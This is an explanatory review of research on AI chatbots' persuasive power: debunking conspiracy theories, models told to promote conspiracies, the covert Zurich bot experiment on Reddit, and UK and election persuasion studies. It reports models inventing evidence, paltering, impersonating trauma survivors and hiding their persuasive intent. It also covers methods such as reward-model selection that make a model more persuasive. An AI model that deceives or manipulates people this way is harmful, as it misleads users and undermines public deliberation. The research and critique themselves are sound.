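Conspiracy beliefs tied to a long-standing prejudice should be harder to change. For *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues recruited 1,224 Americans who endorsed at least one of six such theories, including claims that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events. In January 2025, one group discussed their theory with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had instructions to argue against it. A control group talked with the model about working from home. The researchers told a third group that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy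 theory but gave no arguments against it.

The conversation reduced belief by 13.1 points compared with the control group, about as much as in the 2024 study. It reduced belief by 9.3 points compared with the warning, which implies that the warning alone reduced belief by about 4 points. The 9.3-point difference is evidence that participants were not only trying to please the researchers, because the warning made the desired answer just as obvious.

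Attitudes towards Jews did not improve across the whole sample. But among the 266 people who started with an unfavourable view, the conversation raised favourability by 7.3 points compared with the control group. Some participants therefore changed a general attitude after a conversation about a factual claim. The conversation was somewhat less effective for people who believed the antisemitic theories most strongly.

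Five to six weeks later, 896 participants (73%) returned. Rabb and colleagues report two figures for how much of the fall in belief remained. Average belief in the treatment group was 82.3 before the conversation, 67.4 straight after it and 70.3 at the follow-up, so the fall from the starting point was still 80% as large as it was at first. But a regression that used each person's immediate change to predict their later change gave a persistence of only 49%.

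Rabb and colleagues attribute most of the gap between the 80% and 49% figures to the control group, whose belief fell towards the average before the follow-up. A fall of five or six points would be enough to reconcile the figures. The 80% is too high because it does not account for this drift. The 49% may be somewhat low, because people use rating scales a little inconsistently, and any part of the immediate change that was noise would not reappear a month later. Rabb and colleagues also compared the groups directly at follow-up and found a significant difference in conspiracy beliefs, but not in attitudes towards Jews among those who had started with an unfavourable view.

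Among people who started with an unfavourable view of Jews, the regression estimated that 53% of the change in attitude persisted, about the same as for the factual belief. The group was small, so this is weak evidence, but it does not suggest that changes in factual beliefs last longer than changes in attitudes.

### Theories about breaking news

If chatbots persuade people with facts, they should be less effective against conspiracy theories about very recent events. Costello, Rabb and colleagues tested this after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and after the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Within about a week and a half of each event, they recruited Americans who suspected a conspiracy, 472 for the first experiment and 1,042 for the second. One group discussed its suspicions with a version of Google's Gemini model, a second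 read a list of 15 checked facts about the event, and a third debated cats and dogs with the model.

The conversations lowered belief in the person's own theory by 7.0 points after the Trump shooting and 7.5 points after the Kirk assassination, compared with the debate about pets. These effects are about half as large as those found for established theories. Compared with the list of facts, the conversations lowered belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points, so most of their effect was beyond that of reading similar information on a static page.

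The model's tactics varied with how much was known about the event. Almost nothing was known about the motives of the man who shot at Trump, and the model offered less evidence than in conversations about older theories. It put more emphasis on how little anyone knew yet, asked people what would count as evidence and urged them to rely on credible sources. More was known about the Kirk assassination, and there the model argued much as it did against older theories. The comparison shows that a model can shift people's beliefs about a factual question even when it has few facts to offer, but it can't show which tactics worked, because the researchers did not vary them at random.

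More people dropped out of the debunking conversation than out of the alternatives. In the Trump experiment, 32 people dropped out of it, compared with three in the debate about pets and none in the group that read the list. Costello, Rabb and colleagues counted everyone who dropped out as unchanged. To account for the uneven dropout, they also calculated Lee bounds. The estimated effects stayed above zero, although in the Trump experiment the uncertainty ranges around some of the bounds included zero.

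The follow-ups asked about other events, so they measured whether scepticism had spread to those events, not how much of the original change remained. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, a gunman was found hiding on Trump's property, and Costello and colleagues surveyed 270 of the original believers about it. Those who had talked with the debunking model had roughly half the odds of believing that only a powerful few would ever learn the truth. This result held after the researchers adjusted for who had returned for the follow-up.

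The follow-up to the Kirk experiment was larger, and the researchers had registered its analysis in advance, but its results were less encouraging. A month after the conversations, 872 people answered questions about a shooting and arson attack at a church in Michigan. The debunking group was no less inclined than the control groups to see a conspiracy there (the estimated difference was 0.5 points). Its belief in other popular conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower, just enough to reach statistical significance. When the researchers weighted the answers to account for who had returned, the difference fell to 2.3 points and was no longer significant.

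### When the model argues for the conspiracy

All these experiments used persuasion to make beliefs more accurate. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same method can also make beliefs less accurate. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model then argued for or against it. Because participants started out unsure, their belief had similar room to rise or fall.

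| Model | Change after arguing for the theory | Change after arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to argue accurately | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The figures are changes in points from each person's starting rating. The experiments had no group that discussed an unrelated subject, because the beliefs of such groups had barely changed in earlier experiments. Each version of GPT-4o that was free to invent evidence changed average belief about as much when it promoted a theory as when it debunked one. Very large changes were more common after debunking. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the model argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

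People also did not become wary enough of the misleading model to protect themselves. In the first experiment, they rated the promoting model's arguments as stronger and its manner as more collaborative than the debunking model's, and their trust in AI increased more after talking to it. User satisfaction ratings would therefore be a poor way to detect this sort of manipulation.

Removing the safeguards from GPT-4o made little difference, because the standard version already complied with requests to promote conspiracies in 97% of conversations. Instructing the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments had a much larger effect. It reduced the share of clearly false claims in conversations promoting conspiracies from 22.8% for standard GPT-4o to 5.9%, and cut the rise in belief by roughly two-thirds. Debunking remained about as effective as before.

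The instruction worked in two ways. In about 15% of the promoting conversations, the model no longer argued for the theory and often ended up arguing against it. Belief fell by an average of 14.4 points in those conversations. When the model promoted the theory, it had to use mostly accurate material, and its effect was 64% of that of standard GPT-4o. The remaining effect came largely from paltering, which means selecting or arranging true statements to suggest a false conclusion. A fact-checker who examined each claim separately would not detect paltering.

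GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, behaved as though it already had such an instruction, even though the researchers had explicitly allowed it to invent evidence. When told to promote a conspiracy theory, it argued against the theory in most conversations, and belief fell by 14.0 points. The other three models in that experiment largely complied. So a developer can build in resistance to promoting falsehoods, but in early 2026 most leading developers had not done so reliably.

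Organisers of a value-setting procedure can require an accuracy instruction for a chatbot they supply, but not for one that an outside group uses to lobby participants. Many disputes about what an AI should value are also about priorities rather than checkable facts. A model could argue one side of such a dispute using only true statements, so an accuracy instruction would probably restrain it less than such an instruction restrained GPT-4o on conspiracies.

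An immediate correction more than reversed the increase in belief. After people had rated their belief, the researchers told those whom the model had misled that it had done so, and gave them a second conversation that rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. With standard GPT-4o, it fell by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below the start. Some of this drop may be a reaction to learning of the deception, since people received that news and the rebuttal together.

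The correction was ethically necessary, but it prevented these experiments from showing how long a belief promoted by a chatbot would have lasted. The lasting effect found in the 2024 study came from debunking, so it doesn't establish whether a false belief would last as long or disappear without a correction.

Debunking and promotion differed more in their effects on public behaviour than on private belief. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. Debunking reduced the share of people willing to post in favour of their theory by 23.9 percentage points. Promotion raised it by at most 8.8 points with any model, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. People may be more careful about what they say in public when they suspect it could be false. If the same holds for disputes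 about AI, an anonymous vote would reflect a chatbot's influence more fully than a discussion where members speak under their own names.

### Why the effect seemed to last

Costello and colleagues found little sign of fading after two months, whereas Lin and colleagues found that only about a third of the change in candidate preferences remained after just over one month. Part of this difference comes from how the researchers calculated persistence. The 49% for antisemitic beliefs comes from the same kind of regression as Lin and colleagues' 34%, and these two figures are much closer. Changes in conspiracy beliefs may still last better than changes in political preferences, but the difference looks smaller than the original two-month result suggests.

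Differences in who returned for the follow-up can't explain much of that result. About 86% of participants returned, and three-quarters of the immediate effect remained even assuming everyone else went back to their old belief. Such differences are a more serious problem for the claim that debunking one theory protects people against the next, because adjusting for them removed the only significant difference in the follow-up to the Kirk experiment.

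Costello and colleagues offered a psychological explanation. People tend to change their minds more lastingly when they think through evidence than when they respond to superficial cues, and evidence can settle whether a specific factual belief is true. Two months after learning why a skyscraper can collapse without explosives, a person still has that reason to doubt a theory about the attacks of 11 September 2001. A preference between two candidates depends on many considerations, and one conversation adds only a few.

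This is plausible, but the experiments on mechanism support it only indirectly. Evidence may cause the immediate change without making it last. To test whether it does both, researchers would need to follow up people who had conversations with and without facts. The antisemitic theories were also factual claims, and the model rebutted them with evidence, yet about half of that effect had disappeared within six weeks, according to the regression estimate.

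New information seems a weaker explanation for how much beliefs changed. In the first promotion experiment, people said they heard more new information from the model that argued for their theory than from the one that argued against it, with average ratings of 6.2 and 5.1 out of 10. Yet the two models changed average belief by about the same amount. These ratings don't show whether novelty helps a change last.

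A lack of counter-argument afterwards may matter more. Someone who has stopped believing in a plot to kill John F. Kennedy probably hears little about it over the next two months, whereas a voter near the end of a campaign hears from the other side every day. The corrections in the promotion experiments show how quickly a new belief can weaken when someone argues against it. Researchers could test this directly by showing half of the persuaded participants new arguments for their old theory in the weeks before the follow-up. If belief returned only in that group, the two-month result would be a poor guide to a public consultation, where participants who change their minds are likely to keep hearing from people who disagree.

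## The unauthorised experiment on Reddit's r/changemyview, 2024–2025

Most participants in the experiments described so far were paid volunteers who knew they were taking part in research. A team at the University of Zurich instead tested language models on people who did not know they were in an experiment or arguing with a machine. From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a debating forum on Reddit, from accounts that posed as ordinary users. They reported that these comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human comments did. They abandoned publication after an outcry, so the only account of their results is a short anonymous draft.

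### How the forum works

On r/changemyview, which has almost 4 million members, someone posts an opinion with their reasons and other users try to change their mind. The rules require every direct reply to challenge at least part of the opinion, while replies further down may agree with it. If a comment leads the poster to reconsider, they answer it with the symbol Δ, called a delta. A poster can award several deltas in one discussion, for anything from a small change of view to a complete reversal. *I understand your perspective* (2026) explains that anyone with a Reddit account can comment, so the poster usually receives several competing arguments.

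Deltas make the forum useful for research on persuasion because they mark the arguments that persuaded someone. OpenAI had already tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The Zurich team wanted to test a model in live debates there.

### The AI accounts and their comments

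The draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), sets out the procedure. Software discarded posts that required knowledge of events after 2023 and randomly assigned each remaining post to receive one type of comment:

- **Generic:** the models saw only the post.
- **Personalised:** the models also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had guessed from the person's last 100 posts and comments.
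- **Community-aligned:** the comment came from a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained on past comments that had earned deltas.

For each post, the software generated 16 possible replies. A language model then compared them in a knockout tournament, and the winning reply appeared on the forum after a delay of at least ten minutes.

The researchers set up 34 accounts, but Reddit hid the posts of 21 of them within two weeks, according to The Washington Post's *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025). The researchers kept using the other 13. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 1,783 comments, which earned 137 deltas, but the archive that moderators later released contains 1,532 comments from 33 accounts.

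Many of the accounts claimed to be people with relevant experience. In *META* (2025), the CMV Mod Team, which runs the forum, listed accounts claiming to be a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reported another that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. For *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) had a language model classify every comment in the archive, and it found a first-person claim to some identity or experience in 42.9% of them.

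The planned instructions barred the models from lying about facts but let them make up a persona, according to Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*. An instruction to be accurate had sharply reduced GPT-4o's ability to promote conspiracy theories, but an instruction that exempts personas leaves a model free to invent testimony that no reader can check.

### The reported delta rates

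The accounts commented on 1,061 posts. The researchers dropped every post that someone later deleted, which left 478.

| Type of comment | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised AI | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic AI | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| Community-aligned AI | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Human baseline | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

The human baseline comes from comments posted by ordinary users. The researchers included only direct replies to a post, since only those have to challenge it. They counted a reply as successful if it led to a delta anywhere in the thread beneath it, even for someone else's follow-up, which favours the human commenters.

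The draft also ranks the AI comments against individual users who had commented at least 30 times in the year before the experiment. The personalised comments earned deltas more often than 99% of these users, and more often than 98% of those who had also collected at least 30 deltas before that year. This comparison is fairer than the one with the overall baseline, which includes people who rarely post and may put in little effort.

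### Problems with the comparison

The political scientist Kevin Munger objected that even the ranking against individual users controlled for neither effort nor truth (Munger, in *do not worry about ethical implications*). Each AI comment was the best of 16 long drafts, and few people would put that much work into a comment. Human users also chose which posts to answer, while the software commented on posts that passed its filter. To compare AI with humans properly, the researchers would have had to assign some posts at random to recruited human writers, but they randomised posts only among the types of AI comment.

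The AI accounts usually replied quickly, and early comments may attract more attention, but the AI advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for the time between post and comment. The comparison assumes that the human commenters wrote their own arguments. The Atlantic's *'The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen'* (2025) pointed out that some may have used AI.

Munger's more serious complaint is about the deleted posts, which are a form of attrition. If posters who found the AI unconvincing were more likely to delete their posts, the remaining sample would exaggerate the AI's success. Munger thought this could explain the entire effect.

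The deletions may have inflated the gap between the AI's success rate and the human rate, but they probably don't account for all of it. As a rough estimate, if each type of comment had about a third of the 478 posts, the reported rates imply about 70 successful comments. Even if the AI had failed on all 583 discarded posts, its success rate would have been 70 out of 1,061, or 6.6%, more than double the human rate.

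Even with these corrections, a delta rate would not measure persuasion as the earlier experiments did. A delta is a single public report from the person who posted. One poster may award a delta after conceding a single exception to their view, while another who has moved much further may leave without replying. Posters don't rate their opinions before or after the exchange, so a delta doesn't show how far they moved. Thousands of other people may have read the same exchange, but nobody measured their views.

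The AI's success rate can also overstate its effect if it wins deltas that human commenters would otherwise have won. Suppose a few human replies would have persuaded the author of a post about teachers' pay to reconsider. If an AI account makes the same argument first and gets the delta, its success rate rises, but the author ends up with the same opinion they would have reached without it. The researchers could have measured the AI's contribution by leaving a random group of posts without an AI comment and comparing how many authors in each group awarded a delta to anyone. Control groups are possible even in tests of covert persuasion. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment that used one and found a shift of just 0.034 standard deviations.

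The people in the experiment were also unusually willing to change their minds. They had joined a forum that rewards persuasive replies, posted an opinion and asked strangers to argue against it. The 18% delta rate is therefore a poor guide to how often a hidden chatbot would persuade someone who had not asked for an argument. It is more relevant to the discussion stage of a citizens' assembly on AI, where organisers ask members to listen to the other side and reconsider.

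The comparison among the AI comments is more reliable, because the researchers randomly assigned each post a type of comment. Personalised comments did only 1.2 percentage points better than generic ones, and by a rough calculation the data are compatible with anything from a 7-point disadvantage to a 10-point advantage. Profiling users, which caused much of the anger, therefore brought no detectable benefit. This is consistent with the much larger UK experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, whose participants had all consented. Training a model on successful human comments seems to have made it less persuasive, though the draft does not explain why.

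The researchers also never asked the posters about their views later. A delta records what someone was willing to write that day, so the study provides no evidence about how long any changes lasted.

### The dispute over consent

The university's ethics committee had reviewed the plan in April 2024 as one of four studies on whether AI could reduce political polarisation. It called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The committee's advice was not binding, and according to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025), the researchers did not follow it.

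The moderators also said that the researchers had told the committee they would test arguments based on values, then switched to personalised arguments without consulting it again. In their instructions to the model that profiled users, the researchers falsely stated that the users had given informed consent, as 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reported.

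The researchers argued that people behave differently when they know someone is trying to persuade them, and that a malicious operator would not warn them, so a study with consent would miss the situation that matters most. They pointed out that the posters had asked for counter-arguments and that a team member had reviewed every comment for harm. Their accounts posted only 10 to 15 times a day on a forum with about 7,000 daily contributions. They also said that the ethics committee had approved the study and accepted that prior consent was impractical.

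Critics replied that the posters had agreed to hear from other people, and that the forum bans undisclosed AI. Angeliki Kerasidou, a bioethicist at the University of Oxford, told The Washington Post that high social value can justify deception in research, but that respect for persons rests on informed consent. Casey Fiesler, who studies online communities at the University of Colorado, rejected the claim that the risk was low. Others said the experiment harmed the whole forum, because members can no longer assume that a stranger's story comes from a person. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias wrote that the experiment was without question unethical.

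The researchers were right that warning individual users would have changed what they were trying to measure. But that doesn't explain why they failed to ask the moderators, who could have agreed on the forum's behalf without telling members which comments came from AI. The moderators have since said they would have refused, but a likely refusal is a poor reason not to ask. The experiment also didn't require an account to pose as a rape survivor, because a hidden AI can argue without inventing a trauma. By Kerasidou's standard, only a large scientific benefit could justify the deception, and a study without a proper human comparison or a follow-up could not provide one.

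*Towards Designing Social Interventions For Online Climate Change Denialism Discussions* (2025) describes a less deceptive design, in which the accounts were labelled as research bots in their profiles. The disclosure was only partial, since some members may never have opened the profiles.

### The response and what followed

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators asked for an apology and a promise not to publish, and the researchers initially refused both. The moderators also complained to the university, which gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised to consult online communities before similar studies. But the university said it had no power to stop publication, and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate because they were important and the risks were minimal.

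On 26 April the moderators told the forum about the experiment. Two days later Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands against the university and the researchers. Reddit banned the accounts. Within days the researchers decided not to publish. They later made a full apology and permanently stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. One researcher told a colleague that the team was receiving dozens of death threats.

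The university said it would investigate. By early December 2026, neither the outcome of its investigation nor the outcome of Reddit's legal demands appeared to be public.

Jaidka and Ahmed were able to study the AI comments because Reddit allowed the moderators to release them. The archive doesn't label the comments as generic, personalised or community-aligned, so other researchers can't use it to check the reported rates for each type. Jaidka and Ahmed propose that future guidelines require researchers to consult communities and forbid impersonating people in places meant for deliberation. *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots on Reddit* (2026) reports another study without informed consent, in which automated accounts, some posing as human, gave users awards. The researchers planned to inform users through a public post once the study was published.

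The Zurich researchers and Reddit also differ on how easily such accounts can hide. The researchers reported that no forum user had suspected their comments were AI-written, and warned that networks of bots could blend into online communities. Reddit told Research Live that it had identified most of the accounts before the disclosure. Both statements can be true, because a platform can detect suspicious accounts even when their comments look human. Still, 13 accounts kept posting for months. As of November 2026, Reddit asks users to prove they are human only when it already suspects a bot, according to Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026).

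Organisers of an online consultation about AI could close this gap by verifying every participant before the discussion starts. Verification would keep out invented people but would not stop real participants from pasting in arguments a model wrote for them.

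## Large political conversation experiments, 2025

Late in 2025, *Science* and *Nature* each published a large study of how conversations with chatbots change political opinions. Unlike the members of r/changemyview, the participants had agreed to take part in research and to talk with an AI. Both teams asked some of them for their opinions again at least a month later. Hackenburg and colleagues, whose nine-minute conversations were the earlier example of the standard design, tested what makes a model persuasive on British policy questions. Lin and colleagues had models argue for candidates in three national elections.

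### The UK experiments

Researchers from the UK government's AI Security Institute and several universities ran three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025. The experiments involved 42,357 different people, but the published total of 76,977 participants counts people once for each experiment they joined. Across the experiments, participants talked with 19 models, ranging from one far too small to argue well to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, among the most capable of the time. The 707 policy statements covered subjects from rail funding to nuclear weapons, and a few concerned the regulation and ethics of AI.

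Each participant rated one statement on three 0-to-100 scales and explained their view in writing. The model then argued for the statement, under instructions not to reveal that it was trying to persuade them. If the person already agreed, it tried to make them agree more strongly. Most of the control group chatted with a model about a topic such as cats, dogs or phones. Participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but they stayed for seven on average.

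Between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants dropped out after being assigned to a group, and the rate varied by model. In the second experiment, 4.9% of those assigned to GPT-4.5 left, compared with 1.5% of the control group. When Hackenburg and colleagues assumed that everyone who left had kept their original opinion, GPT-4.5's effect in that experiment fell only from 11.4 to 11.0 points.

### What made a model more persuasive

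The researchers varied several features at random, which let them estimate how much each added to the persuasive effect.

| Change | Added effect (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message, GPT-4o | 2.9 |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message, GPT-4.5 | 3.6 |
| Ten times more computation in training | 1.6 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
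| Choosing replies with a reward model, open models | 2.3 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Instruction to rely on facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Personal data about the participant | 0.4 |

Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the written message for GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive for GPT-4.5. The 41% doesn't match the paper's other figures, which put conversation's advantage for GPT-4o at 2.9 points, or 48% of the written message's 6.1-point effect. The mismatch is probably because the 6.1 points cover only people who returned for the follow-up.

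Larger models were more persuasive. The smallest, with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), moved opinions by 1.2 points, and one about 800 times its size moved them by 8.7. Each tenfold increase in computation added 1.8 points among models that the researchers had trained for conversation the same way, but size made no reliable difference among models that companies had trained for conversation by their own methods. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok-3 (9.1), although those two were probably much larger.

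Post-training, the work developers do on a model after its main stage of training, therefore seems to affect persuasiveness more than size does. The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size, yet the difference in persuasiveness between them was larger than the 3.2 points that Hackenburg and colleagues projected from a hundredfold increase in computation. OpenAI doesn't publish what it changed between versions, so we can't tell from this comparison which change made the newer one more persuasive.

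The researchers also tried two ways of training models to persuade. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learned to imitate conversations that had changed people's minds. This added only 0.3 points, which was indistinguishable from zero. The more successful method used a reward model, a second model that predicts which of several possible replies will be most persuasive. It raised a small Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, according to the preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues.

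A model of that size can run on a laptop, where no company can monitor its use or refuse a request. Someone who wanted to influence a public consultation on AI would therefore not need a leading developer's cooperation. The commercial models gained much less from the reward model, perhaps because their possible replies were more alike, so choosing the best one made less difference.

### Why personal data added so little

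Conversations without personal data had a persuasive effect of 8.5 points, and personalisation added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). The researchers tried three ways of personalising. The simplest gave the model the participant's first rating and written explanation. The other two added facts such as age, education, party and trust in AI, and used the personal data to train either the model or the reward model.

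The gain from knowing someone's views and background in advance is small but probably not zero. The experiments did not measure the benefit of responding to the individual, because a model without the data could still respond to whatever the person wrote during the conversation, including their objections. Those responses may be part of the reason conversation beat a fixed message.

### Facts and persuasion

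Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave the models one of eight sets of instructions. One told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. Others told it to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values, describe what other people believe, or practise deep canvassing, in which a campaigner listens at length before arguing. The most successful set, which told the model to concentrate on facts and evidence, produced an effect of 10.6 points, 27% more than the basic instruction's 8.3. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the basic instruction.

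These results may not apply to human persuaders. Deep canvassing may depend on the sense that another person is listening, and participants may not feel that with a machine. The researchers had GPT-4o check a sample of 1,000 conversations, and the models had mostly used the strategy they were told to use. No human checked how well the models had used it.

To find out why the factual instruction worked, the researchers counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. Instructions that produced more claims also persuaded people more, by about 0.3 points of attitude change per additional claim (interval 0.23 to 0.38). The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts and fewer than 10 under other instructions.

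The counts came from GPT-4o and correlated at 0.87 with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages. The pattern also appeared when the researchers replaced the counts with participants' ratings of how much they had learned. Information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effects across all conditions, and for 75% among the commercial models.

The evidence that the claims themselves persuaded people is weaker than it appears from these figures. The researchers randomly assigned instructions, not numbers of claims, and an instruction to use evidence may also make a model sound more confident or stay closer to the subject. Information density also explains little of the reward model's effect. In the open models, the reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation, which at 0.3 points each would be worth about 0.35 points, but the actual gain was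 2.3 points. Most of the gain must have come from something else, such as better-chosen facts or a better reply to the person's last objection.

### The cost in accuracy

A version of GPT-4o with web search scored all 466,769 claims from 0 to 100 for accuracy. Its scores correlated at 0.84 with those of the professional fact-checkers. It scored 81% of the claims above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate.

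The changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The newer GPT-4o was much more persuasive than the older one but had a share of accurate claims 12.5 percentage points lower. Supervised fine-tuning made the open models more accurate but no more persuasive.

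The false claims were not necessarily what persuaded people. In one condition, the researchers told a large Llama model to invent evidence whenever that would help. It was 0.7 points less persuasive than the same model told to use real evidence, a difference that could be due to chance. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Comparing all the conditions gives better evidence. Among conditions with equal numbers of claims, those with more inaccurate claims were not significantly more persuasive in any of the four sets of conversations, and they were less persuasive in two.

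David Rand, who co-wrote both papers, likewise said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that lies are not more compelling than the truth. A model that has to keep producing facts probably uses up the well-established ones first and then makes less certain claims, so errors accumulate as a by-product.

In the conspiracy experiments, an instruction to be accurate made a model much less persuasive, which seems to conflict with the results here. But a model arguing for a false theory has few true facts to use, while one arguing about rail funding has plenty for either side.

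### The most persuasive combination

Campaigners would presumably combine whichever methods work. To estimate the combined effect, the researchers used a statistical model to predict how persuasive each combination of language model, training, instructions and personalisation would be. They then measured how far opinions had moved in the 500 conversations with the highest predictions.

| | Average conversation | Most persuasive conditions |
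|---|---|---|
| Effect on everyone (points) | 9.4 | 15.9 |
| Effect on people who initially disagreed (points) | 15.2 | 26.1 |
| Fact-checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.5 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16% | 30% |

The researchers made each prediction without using the conversation it was for, which avoids the bias that inflated the result for the best propaganda articles. But the 500 conversations came from a mixture of conditions, and no one ran a new experiment with the best combination.

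Multiplying the last two rows gives nearly seven inaccurate claims in each of these conversations, compared with about one in an average conversation. The participant would see all of them within about ten minutes, faster than a moderator could check them.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the main limit on how much language models persuade people outside an experiment is people's willingness to talk to them. Long conversations full of evidence were the most persuasive, but few people seek out such conversations about politics. This limit is weaker in a consultation, because its members have already agreed to take part.

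### One month later in the UK

Only the first of the three experiments had a follow-up. Its participants held two conversations, the first about one of ten issues and the second about an issue from the much longer list. The follow-up estimates cover people assigned to the August 2024 version of GPT-4o who gave their opinion both right after the conversation and a month later.

| | Effect straight after (points) | Effect one month later (points) | Retention |
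|---|---|---|---|
| First conversation with GPT-4o | 8.80 | 3.17 | 36% |
| Second conversation with GPT-4o | 8.99 | 3.75 | 42% |
| 200-word message by GPT-4o | 6.05 | 3.00 | 50% |

These are the most reliable retention figures for political attitudes from 2025. They come from direct comparisons of the randomised groups, using the same people at both times, with about 7,000 people for the first issue and 19,000 for the second. The 95% confidence intervals for the remaining effects are 2.1 to 4.2 points and 2.9 to 4.6 points, so retention could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to a half.

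The sample sizes in the regression tables imply that about two-thirds of the eligible participants returned for the follow-up. The follow-up on conspiracy beliefs lost far fewer, at 14%. If everyone who didn't return had gone back to their old opinion, roughly 24% of the overall effect would have lasted for the first conversation and 28% for the second. That assumption is pessimistic, since people skip follow-up surveys for many reasons unrelated to their opinions.

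Straight after treatment, conversation was clearly more persuasive than the written message, but a month later their effects were almost the same, at 3.2 points for conversation and 3.0 for the message. This decline in conversation's advantage was statistically significant (p = 0.02). The estimate for the message is imprecise, with an interval from 1.5 to 4.5 points, so conversation may have kept some of its advantage. On this evidence, though, most of the extra persuasion from conversation was short-lived. A chatbot would be more effective than a leaflet for a vote held the same day, but a leaflet might do about as well for a vote held a month later.

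The researchers have no follow-up estimates for the other models in the first experiment or for any model in the later two experiments, which included GPT-4.5, Grok-3, the more persuasive version of GPT-4o and every model trained for persuasion. It is therefore unknown whether 36–42% of a 16-point effect would also last a month. The share that lasted would be lower if the extra persuasion faded as quickly as conversation's advantage over the written message did. Later work followed up on newer models after five to ten months.

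### Elections in three countries

Lin and colleagues studied something harder to change, people's choice between two well-known politicians during a campaign. In the US experiment, 2,306 people each had a three-round conversation with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Each participant first named the policy issue or personal quality that mattered most to them and explained why, and the model used these answers. It could also search the internet for current information.

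According to the paper's supplement, the researchers told participants beforehand that the AI was neutral and non-judgemental, and revealed only afterwards that it had been instructed to persuade them. This conflicts with the Nature Asia summary cited earlier, which reported that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. If the supplement is right, participants had less reason to change their answers to please the researchers, but also less reason to be wary of the AI.

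In the US, the models shifted people by 2 to 3 points on a scale from 0 (strongly for Harris) to 100 (strongly for Trump), and the effect was larger in conversations about policy than in those about character. According to Vargiu and Nai, the models were better at winning over people who had opposed the models' candidate than at strengthening the support of those already in favour.

Trump supporters who talked with the pro-Trump model rated themselves 2.6 points more likely to vote than before, and Harris supporters who talked with the pro-Harris model rated themselves 2.4 points more likely. Neither model significantly raised this rating among the other candidate's supporters. Most participants had already said they were certain to vote, so the increases came mainly from the minority who had been less sure.

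In Canada, 1,530 people talked with models that supported Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre, and in Poland, 2,118 talked with models that supported Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki. The next table shows how the conversations changed the share of people who said they would vote for each candidate, compared with people who talked with a model that supported the rival candidate.

| Election | Candidate | Difference in vote share (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
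|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2024 | Harris | 3.1 | 1.8 to 4.4 |
| US, 2024 | Trump | 2.2 | 1.0 to 3.4 |
| Canada, 2025 | Carney | 8.4 | 5.1 to 11.8 |
| Canada, 2025 | Poilievre | 9.8 | 6.7 to 12.9 |
| Poland, 2025 | Trzaskowski | 9.5 | 4.5 to 14.4 |
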